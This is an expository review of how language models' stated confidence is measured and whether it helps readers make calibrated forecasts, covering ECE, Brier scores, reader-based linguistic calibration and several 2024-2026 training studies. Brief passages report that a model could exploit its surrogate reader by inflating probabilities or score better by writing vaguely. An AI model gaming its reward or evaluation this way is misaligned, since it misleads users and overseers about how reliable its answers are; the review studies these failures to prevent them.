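# Measuring whether a language model's stated confidence helps people make calibrated forecasts

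## From a model's stated confidence to a person's forecast

When a large language model answers a question, it often indicates how likely the answer is to be true. This indication is the model's stated confidence, and it can be a number, as in "80% sure", or a word such as "probably". People who ask a model about a drug dose, a point of law or next year's inflation can seldom check the answer immediately, so they rely on how sure it sounds. They then form their own probability, called the user forecast, and act on it.

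Researchers usually test a language model's stated confidence by comparing it with the facts. Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the claims that a model puts at 70% should turn out to be true. Much of the mathematics comes from weather forecasting, where in 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that researchers still use. People use a model's answers, like weather forecasts, to make decisions, and even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence can leave its readers with badly calibrated forecasts. Measuring the effect on readers is harder than measuring the model's calibration, and researchers disagree about what exactly to measure.

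### The chain from probability to payoff

Suppose a traveller asks a model whether a small museum opens on Mondays. If she asked ten times, the model would answer "yes" seven times and "no" three times. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a model's internal confidence by this kind of agreement under repeated sampling; other researchers compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Suppose it is 0.7 here. The model writes, "The museum is probably open on Mondays." The traveller takes "probably" to mean about 80%, but she remembers finding other museums in the town shut on a Monday, so she settles on 60%. She would gain as much from a visit as she would lose from a wasted trip, so any forecast above 50% justifies going. She goes, and her payoff depends on whether the museum is open.

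Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. The model's internal probability may be miscalibrated. For example, only half of the claims on which 70% of its samples agree might be true.

A model's wording may not match its internal probability. It might write "The museum is open on Mondays" without a hedge even when its internal confidence is low. Yona and colleagues describe a measure of how well the two match, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that the decisiveness of the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. State-of-the-art models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. This mismatch matters because users see only the generated text, not the probabilities behind it (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

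Readers may then misjudge the words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), a review, reports that people rely heavily on verbal expressions of uncertainty, but that superficial features such as the length of an answer also influence them. It also cites evidence that modern models translate words like "likely" into numbers much as the human population does. This agreement is on average, so one reader could still take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%.

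A person can read the model's confidence correctly and still make a poor forecast. The traveller's memory of shut museums may be sound evidence or a coincidence. Her forecast also depends on user skill, which includes her knowledge, her ability to judge the model, and her ability to express a belief as a probability. Steyvers and Peters note that people without expertise in a subject are worse at assessing the expertise of others, so the users who most need the model's confidence may be the least able to discount it.

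Someone who believes there is a 60% chance that her destination is open may still stay at home, because she hates wasted trips or has misjudged what is at stake. The payoff also depends on luck, since someone who acts on a well-founded 60% forecast will still find the place closed four times in ten. An observer therefore has to average payoffs over many decisions to learn much about the forecasts behind them.

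A reader's adjustment can also cancel a model's error. If a model states 90% for claims that are true 70% of the time, it is overconfident, but a reader who has learned to subtract 20 points from its figures will be calibrated on those claims. A model's calibration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for its reader's calibration.

### Calibration, discrimination and the scores for them

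Take $N$ answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a forecaster gives to answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The forecaster may be a model or a person; the formulas are the same. Perfect calibration means that

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ that the forecaster uses. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The analyst sorts the forecasts into $M$ groups of similar confidence, or bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them:

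$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of forecasts in bin $m$, $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of them that were right and $\bar{p}_m$ is their mean probability. The reader ECE is this formula applied to the forecasts of someone who has read the model's text. ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins, so small differences between studies are hard to interpret.

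A worse defect of ECE is that a forecaster can bring it to zero by stating the overall accuracy every time, without knowing anything about individual answers. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a calibrated model that divided all its probabilities by ten would keep the same AUROC but would no longer be calibrated.

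The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The proof takes one line. Suppose someone believes a claim with probability $q$ and reports $r$. The expected score is

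$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and since the last term does not depend on the report, the minimum lies at $r = q$. Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. If an experimenter scored people on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, $|r-y|$, someone who believed 70% would do best to report 100%. Anyone who pays participants for accurate probabilities has to avoid that trap.

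### Two forecasters with no calibration error

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. Forecaster A gives every answer a 70% chance of being right. Forecaster B gives 60 answers a 90% chance and the remaining 40 a 40% chance, and 54 of the first group and 16 of the second are right. Both forecasters have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because each probability they state equals the fraction of those answers that are right.

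A's Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. B's squared errors total 0.54 for the 54 right answers at 90%, 4.86 for the 6 wrong ones, 5.76 for the 16 right answers at 40% and 3.84 for the 24 wrong ones. These sum to 15 over 100 answers, so B's Brier score is 0.15.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 where such a difference comes from. If the forecaster uses $K$ distinct probabilities $P_k$, each on $n_k$ occasions, and a share $\bar{y}_k$ of those answers is right, while $\bar{y}$ is the share right overall, then

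$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers in each of the forecaster's groups is from the overall share, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts on the same set. In the example, uncertainty is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ and reliability is zero for both forecasters. A's resolution is zero and B's is $0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.3^2 = 0.06$, which accounts for all of B's advantage.

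Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets reliability as the improvement in Brier score from replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed at that value. An analyst with enough past data can make this replacement without knowing anything about the subject. It cannot give A any of B's resolution, because A has put every answer in one group. Siegert also warns that the decomposition's three terms do not quite add up to the Brier score when an analyst has to bin forecasts that vary continuously.

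Suppose a person gains 1 point for acting on a right answer, loses 1 point for acting on a wrong one, and scores 0 for abstaining. Acting gains points on average when the forecast exceeds 50%. Someone who relies on A acts on all 100 answers and scores 70 − 30 = 40. Someone who relies on B acts only on the 60 answers at 90% and scores 54 − 6 = 48. Acting on the other 40 would have lost 8 points.

That calculation assumes that the user takes B's probabilities at face value. Suppose instead that B writes "almost certainly" for 90% and "may well be" for 40%, and that the user takes these phrases to mean 99% and 60%. Both are above the user's threshold, so the user acts on everything and earns 40, the same as with A.

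| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 48 |
| Reader of B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 40 |

Although B is perfectly calibrated, its reader's forecasts have a calibration error of 13 percentage points. The reader also has a much better Brier score than A but earns no more than A's user. How much a better forecast increases earnings depends on the stakes. If a wrong action lost half a point, acting would be worthwhile above 33%, so the users of A and B would both act every time and earn 55 points. If a wrong action lost 3 points, acting would be worthwhile only above 75%. A's user would then never act and would earn nothing, while B's user would earn 36 points.

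### How good models' own confidence is in 2026

Models' confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but less than one might expect from good calibration figures. Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from the literature on factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, a range that includes forecaster B. A model can lower its error rate by declining to answer when its confidence is low, but it then also withholds some right answers, just as B's user gives up 16 right answers to avoid 24 wrong ones. To measure this loss, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with near-perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above.

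The exact percentages depend on the distributions that Yona and colleagues chose. Their further claim that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors is a conjecture, and they acknowledge the opposing view that better methods could still extract the missing information from a model's internal states. Some of the AUROC values come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models, but two measurements of a newer model show no sign of improvement. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.79 in mathematics, inside the range, when it stated its confidence after solving the problem, but only 0.50, far below the range and no better than chance, when it did so beforehand.

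A model's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still discriminate between problems it will solve and problems it won't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then tried to resolve them. Its mean stated probability on the 87 valid problems was 0.617, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The AUROC was still 0.714. Murphy's formula, applied to the five confidence bands in the paper's results, gives a reliability term of about 0.27, a resolution of about 0.01 and an uncertainty of about 0.09, so most of the Brier score comes from miscalibration, which relabelling the stated probabilities could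 correct. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide which problem to try first, but would be badly misled by treating them as the actual chances of success. The results are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the model had only nine successes and picked its own problems.

The overconfidence is milder on everyday questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they answered 79% of the questions correctly. The gap was larger on hard questions, and the models were underconfident on easy ones. The average gap for a question set therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

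ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and says 25% each time. The benchmark treats a lower Brier score as better calibration, which is too quick, because the score also falls when a model simply gets more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a constant forecast of 82.7% would have scored about 0.143. The remaining improvement of 0.04 is what the model's confidence added by varying from question to question.

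It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence expresses. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models. Each model answered a question and reported its confidence without being told what would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to give that answer to a user or to abstain by saying "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

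A gap of this kind could arise trivially. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, confidence will predict abstention very well even if it reflects only evidence about the truth. Kumaran therefore took four models that answer without extended reasoning and removed from their reported confidence the part that their answer-token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model would commit to its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This argument assumes that token probabilities are a good proxy for the model's evidence. They are a weaker proxy in reasoning models, where uncertainty is spread over a long chain of steps and where reported confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The finding is therefore best supported for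 models that answer directly. When one of these models reports "90%", the number partly reflects its tendency to stand by its answer, but a reader will naturally take it as the chance that the answer is true.

Developers publish little that would help users correct for any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They offer the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

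### Three views of what to measure

All of these results concern the model itself. There are three ways to measure how its output affects users' forecasts, beliefs and decisions. The first is to score the forecasts that a reader makes from the model's text, and to call the model linguistically calibrated if those forecasts are calibrated. The second is to ask real people how likely they think the model's answers are to be right, and to compare their beliefs with its actual accuracy. The difference is the human calibration gap. The third is to compare the payoffs of people's decisions with a rational benchmark, which is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

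## The case for scoring the reader's forecasts

Calibration tests usually assume that an answer makes one claim with one confidence level. But a doctor who asks a model for a clinical note gets several paragraphs, which might include a likely diagnosis, two alternatives (one hedged), and a dozen test results stated without qualification. The note as a whole is neither right nor wrong, and it has no single confidence level that a researcher could compare with the facts. The doctor's own forecast is easier to check. If she reads the note and then gives condition A a 60% chance, a researcher can include that forecast in a Brier score or ECE calculation.

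*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on this observation with a reader-based definition of linguistic calibration, a training method and a test. Sabrina Mielke and colleagues had used the term in 2022 for single-claim answers whose wording expresses as much confidence as the claim's chance of being true warrants. The newer definition reduces to theirs when a text makes only one claim. It is more useful for longer texts because a forecast reflects everything that influenced the reader, including tone, detail and omissions, so researchers don't need to list these cues or decide how much each one matters.

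### A definition relative to a reader

Suppose a user sends a model a query $q$ and the model generates a text $z$. Later the user faces a question $x$ whose true answer is $y$. Her reader function $f$ maps the question and the text to a forecast $f(x,z)$, which gives a probability for every possible answer. A doctor's forecast, for example, might be 60% for condition A, 30% for B and 10% for C. The model is linguistically calibrated with respect to $f$ if these forecasts are calibrated over the joint distribution of questions, answers and texts.

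With more than two possible answers, calibration can be more or less demanding. Distribution calibration requires the whole forecast to match the frequencies: among all the cases in which the doctor says 60%, 30% and 10%, the three conditions must occur in those proportions. Classwise calibration checks each answer separately, so B must be the right diagnosis in 30% of the cases in which she gives it 30%, whatever she gives the others. Confidence calibration checks only the answer that she thinks likeliest:

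$$\Pr\Bigl(Y=\arg\max_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'} \,\Big|\, \max_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}=c\Bigr)=c \quad\text{for every } c$$

Reader ECE measures departures from confidence calibration, because it sorts forecasts into bins by the probability of the top answer.

Band and colleagues also assume that once the question is fixed, the answer does not depend on the query or the text ($Y \perp (Q,Z) \mid X$). This is trivially true of a question with one settled answer, since no text can change who won the 1966 World Cup. It is false when the text affects the outcome, as a widely read warning about a bank could. It is also false when the question leaves the answer open and the text carries evidence about it. For example, "Will it rain tomorrow?" has different answers on different days, and a text based on today's radar images helps the reader predict which answer is correct. But the proof about decisions uses the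 assumption only to simplify the result, which would still hold if the probabilities of the answers were conditional on the text as well as the question.

The training objective is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer:

$$R(f(x,z),y)=\log f(x,z)_y$$

The log score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, except that higher is better. One of the paper's example questions concerns a classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. The linguistically calibrated model wrote a paragraph that gave *Treasure Island*, the correct answer, a 75% chance, so a reader who adopts that figure scores ln 0.75 = −0.29. Another question asks what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, invented for guns. The model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. The silencer is correct, so a reader who adopts those figures scores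 ln 0.25 = −1.39.

A model trained only for factual accuracy correctly named *Treasure Island* without hedging, which scores 0, but it wrongly stated with equal certainty that Maxim had invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believes this gives the right answer, the silencer, a probability of zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity. In training, Band and colleagues raise such probabilities to 0.0001, which makes the score −9.21. Over the two questions, the unhedged paragraphs therefore average −4.61, compared with −0.84 for the hedged ones.

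The log score is highest when the reader's forecast equals the true distribution of answers. For a trivia question, that distribution puts 100% on one answer, so only a reader who is certain and right reaches the maximum. The objective is still useful when the model's information leaves the answer uncertain, because the forecast with the best expected score then gives each answer its probability of being right given that information. Such forecasts are calibrated. Training may not find them, and Band and colleagues acknowledge that a near-optimal score under a proper scoring rule does not guarantee confidence calibration. They rely on experience with classifiers, where optimising a proper score usually produces calibration.

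### From calibrated forecasts to decisions

Ideally, Band and colleagues would have rewarded the model for the results of its users' decisions. That would have required tracing how what people learned from a text affected their later choices, and working out how much of the outcome was due to the text. They relied instead on a theory linking calibration to decisions, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) had developed for classifiers in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*.

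A decision-maker chooses an action $a$ and suffers a loss $L(a,y)$ that depends on the true answer. A decision rule $\delta$ turns a forecast into an action, and the Bayes rule for $L$ picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. A reader is decision calibrated for a class of losses if the following holds for every loss in the class and every rule $\delta$ that is the Bayes rule for some loss in the class:

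$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim f(x,z)}\bigl[L(\delta(f(x,z)),\hat y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\bigl[L(\delta(f(x,z)),y)\bigr]$$

The left side is the average loss the decision-maker would predict if she treated her forecasts as the truth. The right side is the average loss she actually suffers. If the two are equal, she can estimate her losses accurately in advance. In that case she also has no regret, meaning that no other rule in the class would have given her a lower average loss than the Bayes rule for her own loss.

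How many loss functions this covers depends on the kind of calibration. Distribution calibration covers all of them, while confidence calibration covers the task of answering a question or saying "I don't know". In that task, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and some amount $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for "I don't know". Someone who gives her top answer a probability $p$ expects a loss of $1-p$ if she states it, so she should answer when $p$ is above $1-\beta$, regardless of the rest of her forecast.

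Forecaster B, from the earlier example, gave 60 answers a 90% chance and 40 answers a 40% chance, and was calibrated. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. Someone who shares B's probabilities answers 60 questions and declines 40. She expects to lose 60 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.5 = 26 points, and does, because 6 of her 60 answers are wrong. The reader who took B's phrases to mean 99% and 60% answers all 100 questions. He expects to lose 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.4 = 16.6 points but loses 30. His estimate is 13.4 points too low, and he would have lost 4 fewer points by declining the other 40 questions.

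His error of 13.4 points over 100 questions is 0.134 per question, which equals his ECE. In this task, a reader's estimate of her own average loss can be off by at most the ECE, whatever the value of $\beta$, as long as each bin contains a single probability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration by the payoff that someone loses by trusting the forecasts, which here is 0.04 per question. It also proves that anyone who maximises payoffs can safely act on calibrated predictions as if they were correct.

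"No regret" means only that a user could not have done better by acting differently on the same forecasts. Calibration prevents people from misusing the information in a forecast but does not add information. Forecaster A, who gave every answer 70%, also leaves a user with no regret, but that user loses 30 points, while B's user loses 26.

Confidence calibration also doesn't cover the doctor's problem. If missing condition C would be fatal, her choice of treatment depends on the 10% she gives C, which reader ECE ignores. Classwise calibration would be enough if the decision depended on C alone, and distribution calibration would cover any choice of treatment. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed to achieve distribution calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. They reduced that number by limiting how many actions a decision-maker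 can choose between, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration remains computationally inefficient. The answer to an open-ended question can be any string of text, so distribution calibration, the strictest guarantee, is out of reach. A low reader ECE supports conclusions about when to answer or abstain, but not about every decision a reader might face.

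### How the test works

The test starts with a question that the model being tested did not see in training, taken from a dataset such as TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers. Trivia questions stand in for the questions that arise in real decisions, which Band and colleagues list as a limitation. Anthropic's Claude 2 rewrites the question as an open-ended request for a paragraph on the topic, and the model being tested then writes the paragraph.

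Next, a simulated reader, also Claude 2, receives the original question and the paragraph and is told to ignore what it already knows about the answer. It extracts every answer the paragraph offers, then assigns each a probability based on the text. For the paragraph about the apple barrel, it could assign 75% to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, leaving 5% for any other book.

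Claude then judges whether the top answer means the same as the correct one, since an exact text match would reject paraphrases. Each question gives one pair of numbers, here 0.75 and 1. Band and colleagues sort the pairs into 20 bins by confidence, or 10 bins for human readers, and compute the reader ECE.

A paragraph that offers no answer counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. If a model has not been trained or prompted to express uncertainty, the simulated reader assigns 100% confidence to the first answer in the paragraph, so the model's reader ECE equals its error rate.

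### Training against a surrogate reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They first had to teach it to express uncertainty. For each of 10,000 queries, they sampled eight paragraphs from the model and asked Claude to merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how many of the eight contained each claim. The museum example used the same measure of confidence. They then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs. We can call the result the hedging model.

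The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward was the log score of a reader's forecast, so every paragraph needed a reader. People would have been far too slow and even Claude would have been expensive, so Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude. They set aside 20,000 questions, had the hedging model write paragraphs and collected Claude's forecasts. From these, one small model learned to extract the possible answers from a paragraph, and another learned to give each answer a probability.

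The surrogate rates each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. The model could exploit this by writing text that led the surrogate to give every candidate answer 100%, which would always earn the maximum log score. A penalty prevents it:

$$R(\tilde f(x,z),y)=\log \tilde f(x,z)_y-\lambda\,\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the surrogate's forecast. If its probabilities add up to $Z>1$, the inflation can raise the expected log score by at most $\log Z$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda(Z-1)$. Since $\log Z$ is smaller than $Z-1$, the penalty exceeds the gain for any $\lambda$ above 1. Band and colleagues used $\lambda=5$. A further penalty kept the model close to the hedging model, to limit how far it could exploit other errors in the surrogate.

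They defend the surrogate by arguing that reading is not hard. If a paragraph lists possible answers with percentages, a small model only has to copy them out. This is plausible, but the surrogate probably also shaped the text. If it reads percentages more reliably than phrases such as "fairly sure", training would favor percentages, and many of the confidence statements in the trained model's paragraphs are explicit numbers.

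### Results with simulated and human readers

The comparison model also started from Llama 2 7B and was trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward depended only on whether the paragraph contained the right answer. The table lists reader ECE for this factuality model, the hedging model and the final, reader-trained model, with the accuracy of the reader's top answer in brackets. The human readers judged paragraphs from all three models on 1,008 TriviaQA questions.

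| Reader and questions | Factuality model | Hedging model | Reader-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, TriviaQA | 0.404 (59.6%) | 0.163 (57.4%) | 0.116 (60.1%) |
| Claude, TriviaQA | 0.367 (63.3%) | 0.166 (61.0%) | 0.108 (64.7%) |
| Claude, SciQ (school and college science) | 0.439 (56.1%) | 0.313 (54.9%) | 0.213 (56.9%) |
| Claude, BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.620 (38.0%) | 0.389 (38.5%) | 0.342 (38.9%) |

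The reader-trained model has the lowest reader ECE in every row and is about as accurate as the factuality model or slightly more accurate. It was trained only on trivia, so the science results show that some of its calibration carries over to unfamiliar subjects. But the remaining calibration error on BioASQ is large. If all of that error is overconfidence, Claude gave the top answers an average probability of about 73% when only 39% of them were right.

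Part of the contrast with the factuality model comes from how the test works. Human readers took that model's unhedged claims at 100%, so its ECE of 0.404 equals its error rate. Like forecaster A, it could have brought its ECE close to zero by giving every answer the same chance, about 60%. Band and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence to check whether the reader-trained model had done this. Its confidences covered a wide range and stayed close to the observed accuracy, so it had not learned a constant. However, their result tables give only accuracy and ECE, with no Brier score or AUROC to show how well the forecasts discriminate.

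The hedging model is the better comparison for judging whether scoring readers' forecasts helps, because it differs from the model trained with reinforcement learning only in lacking the reward for those forecasts. With human readers, that reward lowered the ECE from 0.163 to 0.116, about a sixth of the total improvement over the factuality model. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145). Most of the improvement came from the earlier step of teaching the model to report how often its own samples agreed, which requires no scoring of readers. Reinforcement learning contributed more on SciQ, 0.100 of a total improvement of 0.226.

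A model with low reader ECE can also be less useful than a more accurate model with higher reader ECE. When GPT-4 was not asked to hedge, its simulated reader ECE on TriviaQA was 0.220, twice that of the reader-trained model, but 78% of its answers were correct. If a wrong answer loses one point and "I don't know" loses half a point, someone who accepts everything GPT-4 writes loses 22 points per 100 questions. A reader who accepts everything from the smaller, reader-trained model loses 35, and would have to save more than 13 points by choosing when to say "I don't know" to do better than the GPT-4 reader. Both models are long out of date, so the results are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current performance.

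An experiment with biographies offers some support for scoring forecasts instead of individual claims. Band and colleagues asked the models to write about 500 people, split the biographies into separate claims and had Claude check each one against Wikipedia. ECE over the claims was 0.601 for the factuality model and 0.266 for the reader-trained model. Accuracy also rose, from 39.9% to 46.8%, but the hedging model had already reached 44.5% with no reward for accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this gain to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A model can therefore improve its claim-level score by writing vaguely. That is harder when the test fixes the question in advance, because a vague paragraph gives the reader no answer to it.

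Claim-level scoring also needs a reader. Claude had to convert phrases such as "likely" (75%) and "doubtful" (10%) into probabilities, using a table from a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases.

### What the human study tested

The human results matter because Claude trained the surrogate, helped select the final model and served as the simulated reader. Without people, the study could have shown only that a model can learn to write for Claude. However, the human readers had an unusual task. Each one saw the question, the correct answer and the paragraph, then reported the probability that the paragraph implied for its top answer and whether that answer was right. Band and colleagues told them to take the text literally and ignore their own knowledge. The worked examples used explicit percentages to avoid suggesting how to interpret verbal hedges.

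Readers who already know the correct answer might unconsciously assign a lower probability to a paragraph that gets it wrong, which would make their forecasts look better than those of readers who don't know. The factuality model's results suggest that this did not happen with unhedged text. Its ECE equals its error rate, and would have been lower if readers had marked down its false paragraphs. Knowing the answer could still have influenced how readers interpreted ambiguous hedges, which left more room for judgement.

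The readers were also a highly selected group. Band and colleagues gave 117 crowdworkers one question with three paragraphs, and 32 of them responded as expected. Those 32 took a test of about an hour, and the best 15 went on to the main study. Five of the 15 later scored below 0.40 on Cohen's kappa for agreement with Claude, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Band and colleagues dropped these five and removed their labels, which left ten people.

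The exclusions may have been reasonable quality control. All five excluded participants had perfect scores on the long test, and kappa in the paper's agreement tables measures whether two readers agree that an answer is right, which is easy to judge when they can see the correct answer. Such a sharp fall in agreement therefore looks more like inattention than an unusual reading of "probably". But agreement with Claude is a poor criterion for inclusion in a study meant to show whether people and Claude interpret answers the same way.

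Even after this selection, people and Claude often disagreed about confidence. For the reader-trained model, their probabilities had a correlation of 0.626, so one accounts for only about 39% of the variance in the other. Human readers agreed more closely with one another, with a correlation of 0.886, although this comes from only 5% of the sample. The reader ECEs were still similar, at 0.116 for people and 0.108 for Claude. ECE compares averages within bins, so two readers can assign quite different probabilities to the same paragraphs and get the same ECE. Claude was therefore a good guide to average calibration in this study, but this doesn't show that it can predict how a particular person will read a particular text.

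Band and colleagues report a correlation of 0.993 between the probabilities people gave the factuality model's answers and a constant 1. This number is hard to interpret because an ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined. The match between ECE and error rate is clearer evidence that people gave these answers a probability of 100%.

Band and colleagues had a good reason for telling readers to ignore their own knowledge. They were interested in users who rely strongly on the model, as people do when they ask about something they cannot check. The instruction helps separate the effect of the text from the effect of what the reader already knows. If a reader already knows that the boy in the apple barrel is Jim Hawkins, a researcher can't learn anything about the paragraph from her forecast.

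Scoring the reader's forecasts also makes the result specific to that reader, because linguistic calibration is defined relative to a reader. The reader in this study was a careful person who set aside what she knew and took every phrase at face value. Her forecasts from the final model's text had an average calibration error of about 12 percentage points. The doctor with her clinical note has a different reader function, because she has training, a patient in front of her and perhaps a low opinion of language models. Researchers could test people like her under the same definition. Those readers would need to give forecasts before learning the answer and use whatever knowledge they had.

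### Training methods since 2024

Most later training methods do not use human forecasts. Some replace the reader's probability with a simpler response, and others score only the model's stated confidence.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trained a model for its effect on a listener, but the listener only accepted or rejected answers. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, acting as the listener, judged each response with the answer blanked out, so it had to rely on how confident the rest sounded. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated accepting a wrong answer as the worst outcome. With the simulated listener, the AUROC of Mistral-7B, a small model, rose from 0.54 to 0.74 and its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

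Five people then judged answers to 100 questions, having been told that the answers came from a teammate in a trivia game. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left out responses to questions whose answers the annotators already knew, rather than asking them to ignore what they knew. That left 79 responses from the original model and 78 from the trained one, with 37 right answers in each set. People accepted 32 of the original model's wrong answers and 17 of the trained model's. They accepted almost the same number of right answers from each, 31 from the original model and 30 from the trained one.

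This is a more natural task than reading off a probability with the correct answer visible, and it produces a decision. It still doesn't measure calibration, because the annotators gave no probabilities, and someone who accepts an answer may be 55% or 99% sure of it. Part of the gain may also come from the trained model declining to answer more often, since annotators can't accept an answer that the model hasn't given. In the automated test, it declined to answer 25% of questions, compared with 0.8% before training.

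Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, removed the reader altogether. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, asks a model for an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best report is $q=p$, and the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its probability honestly. The log score would not work here because its expected reward at $q=p$ is $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is −0.19 when $p=0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certainly wrong. A model could therefore earn more by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence than by giving an answer with an even chance of being right. Band and colleagues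 could use the log score safely because they scored the probability of the true answer to a question, not the probability of whatever answer the model chose.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the method had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On six datasets from other domains, average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These improvements in calibration are larger than those Band and colleagues achieved by rewarding readers' forecasts after fine-tuning, but they concern a different quantity, because Damani and colleagues score the number the model states, whether or not anyone would believe it.

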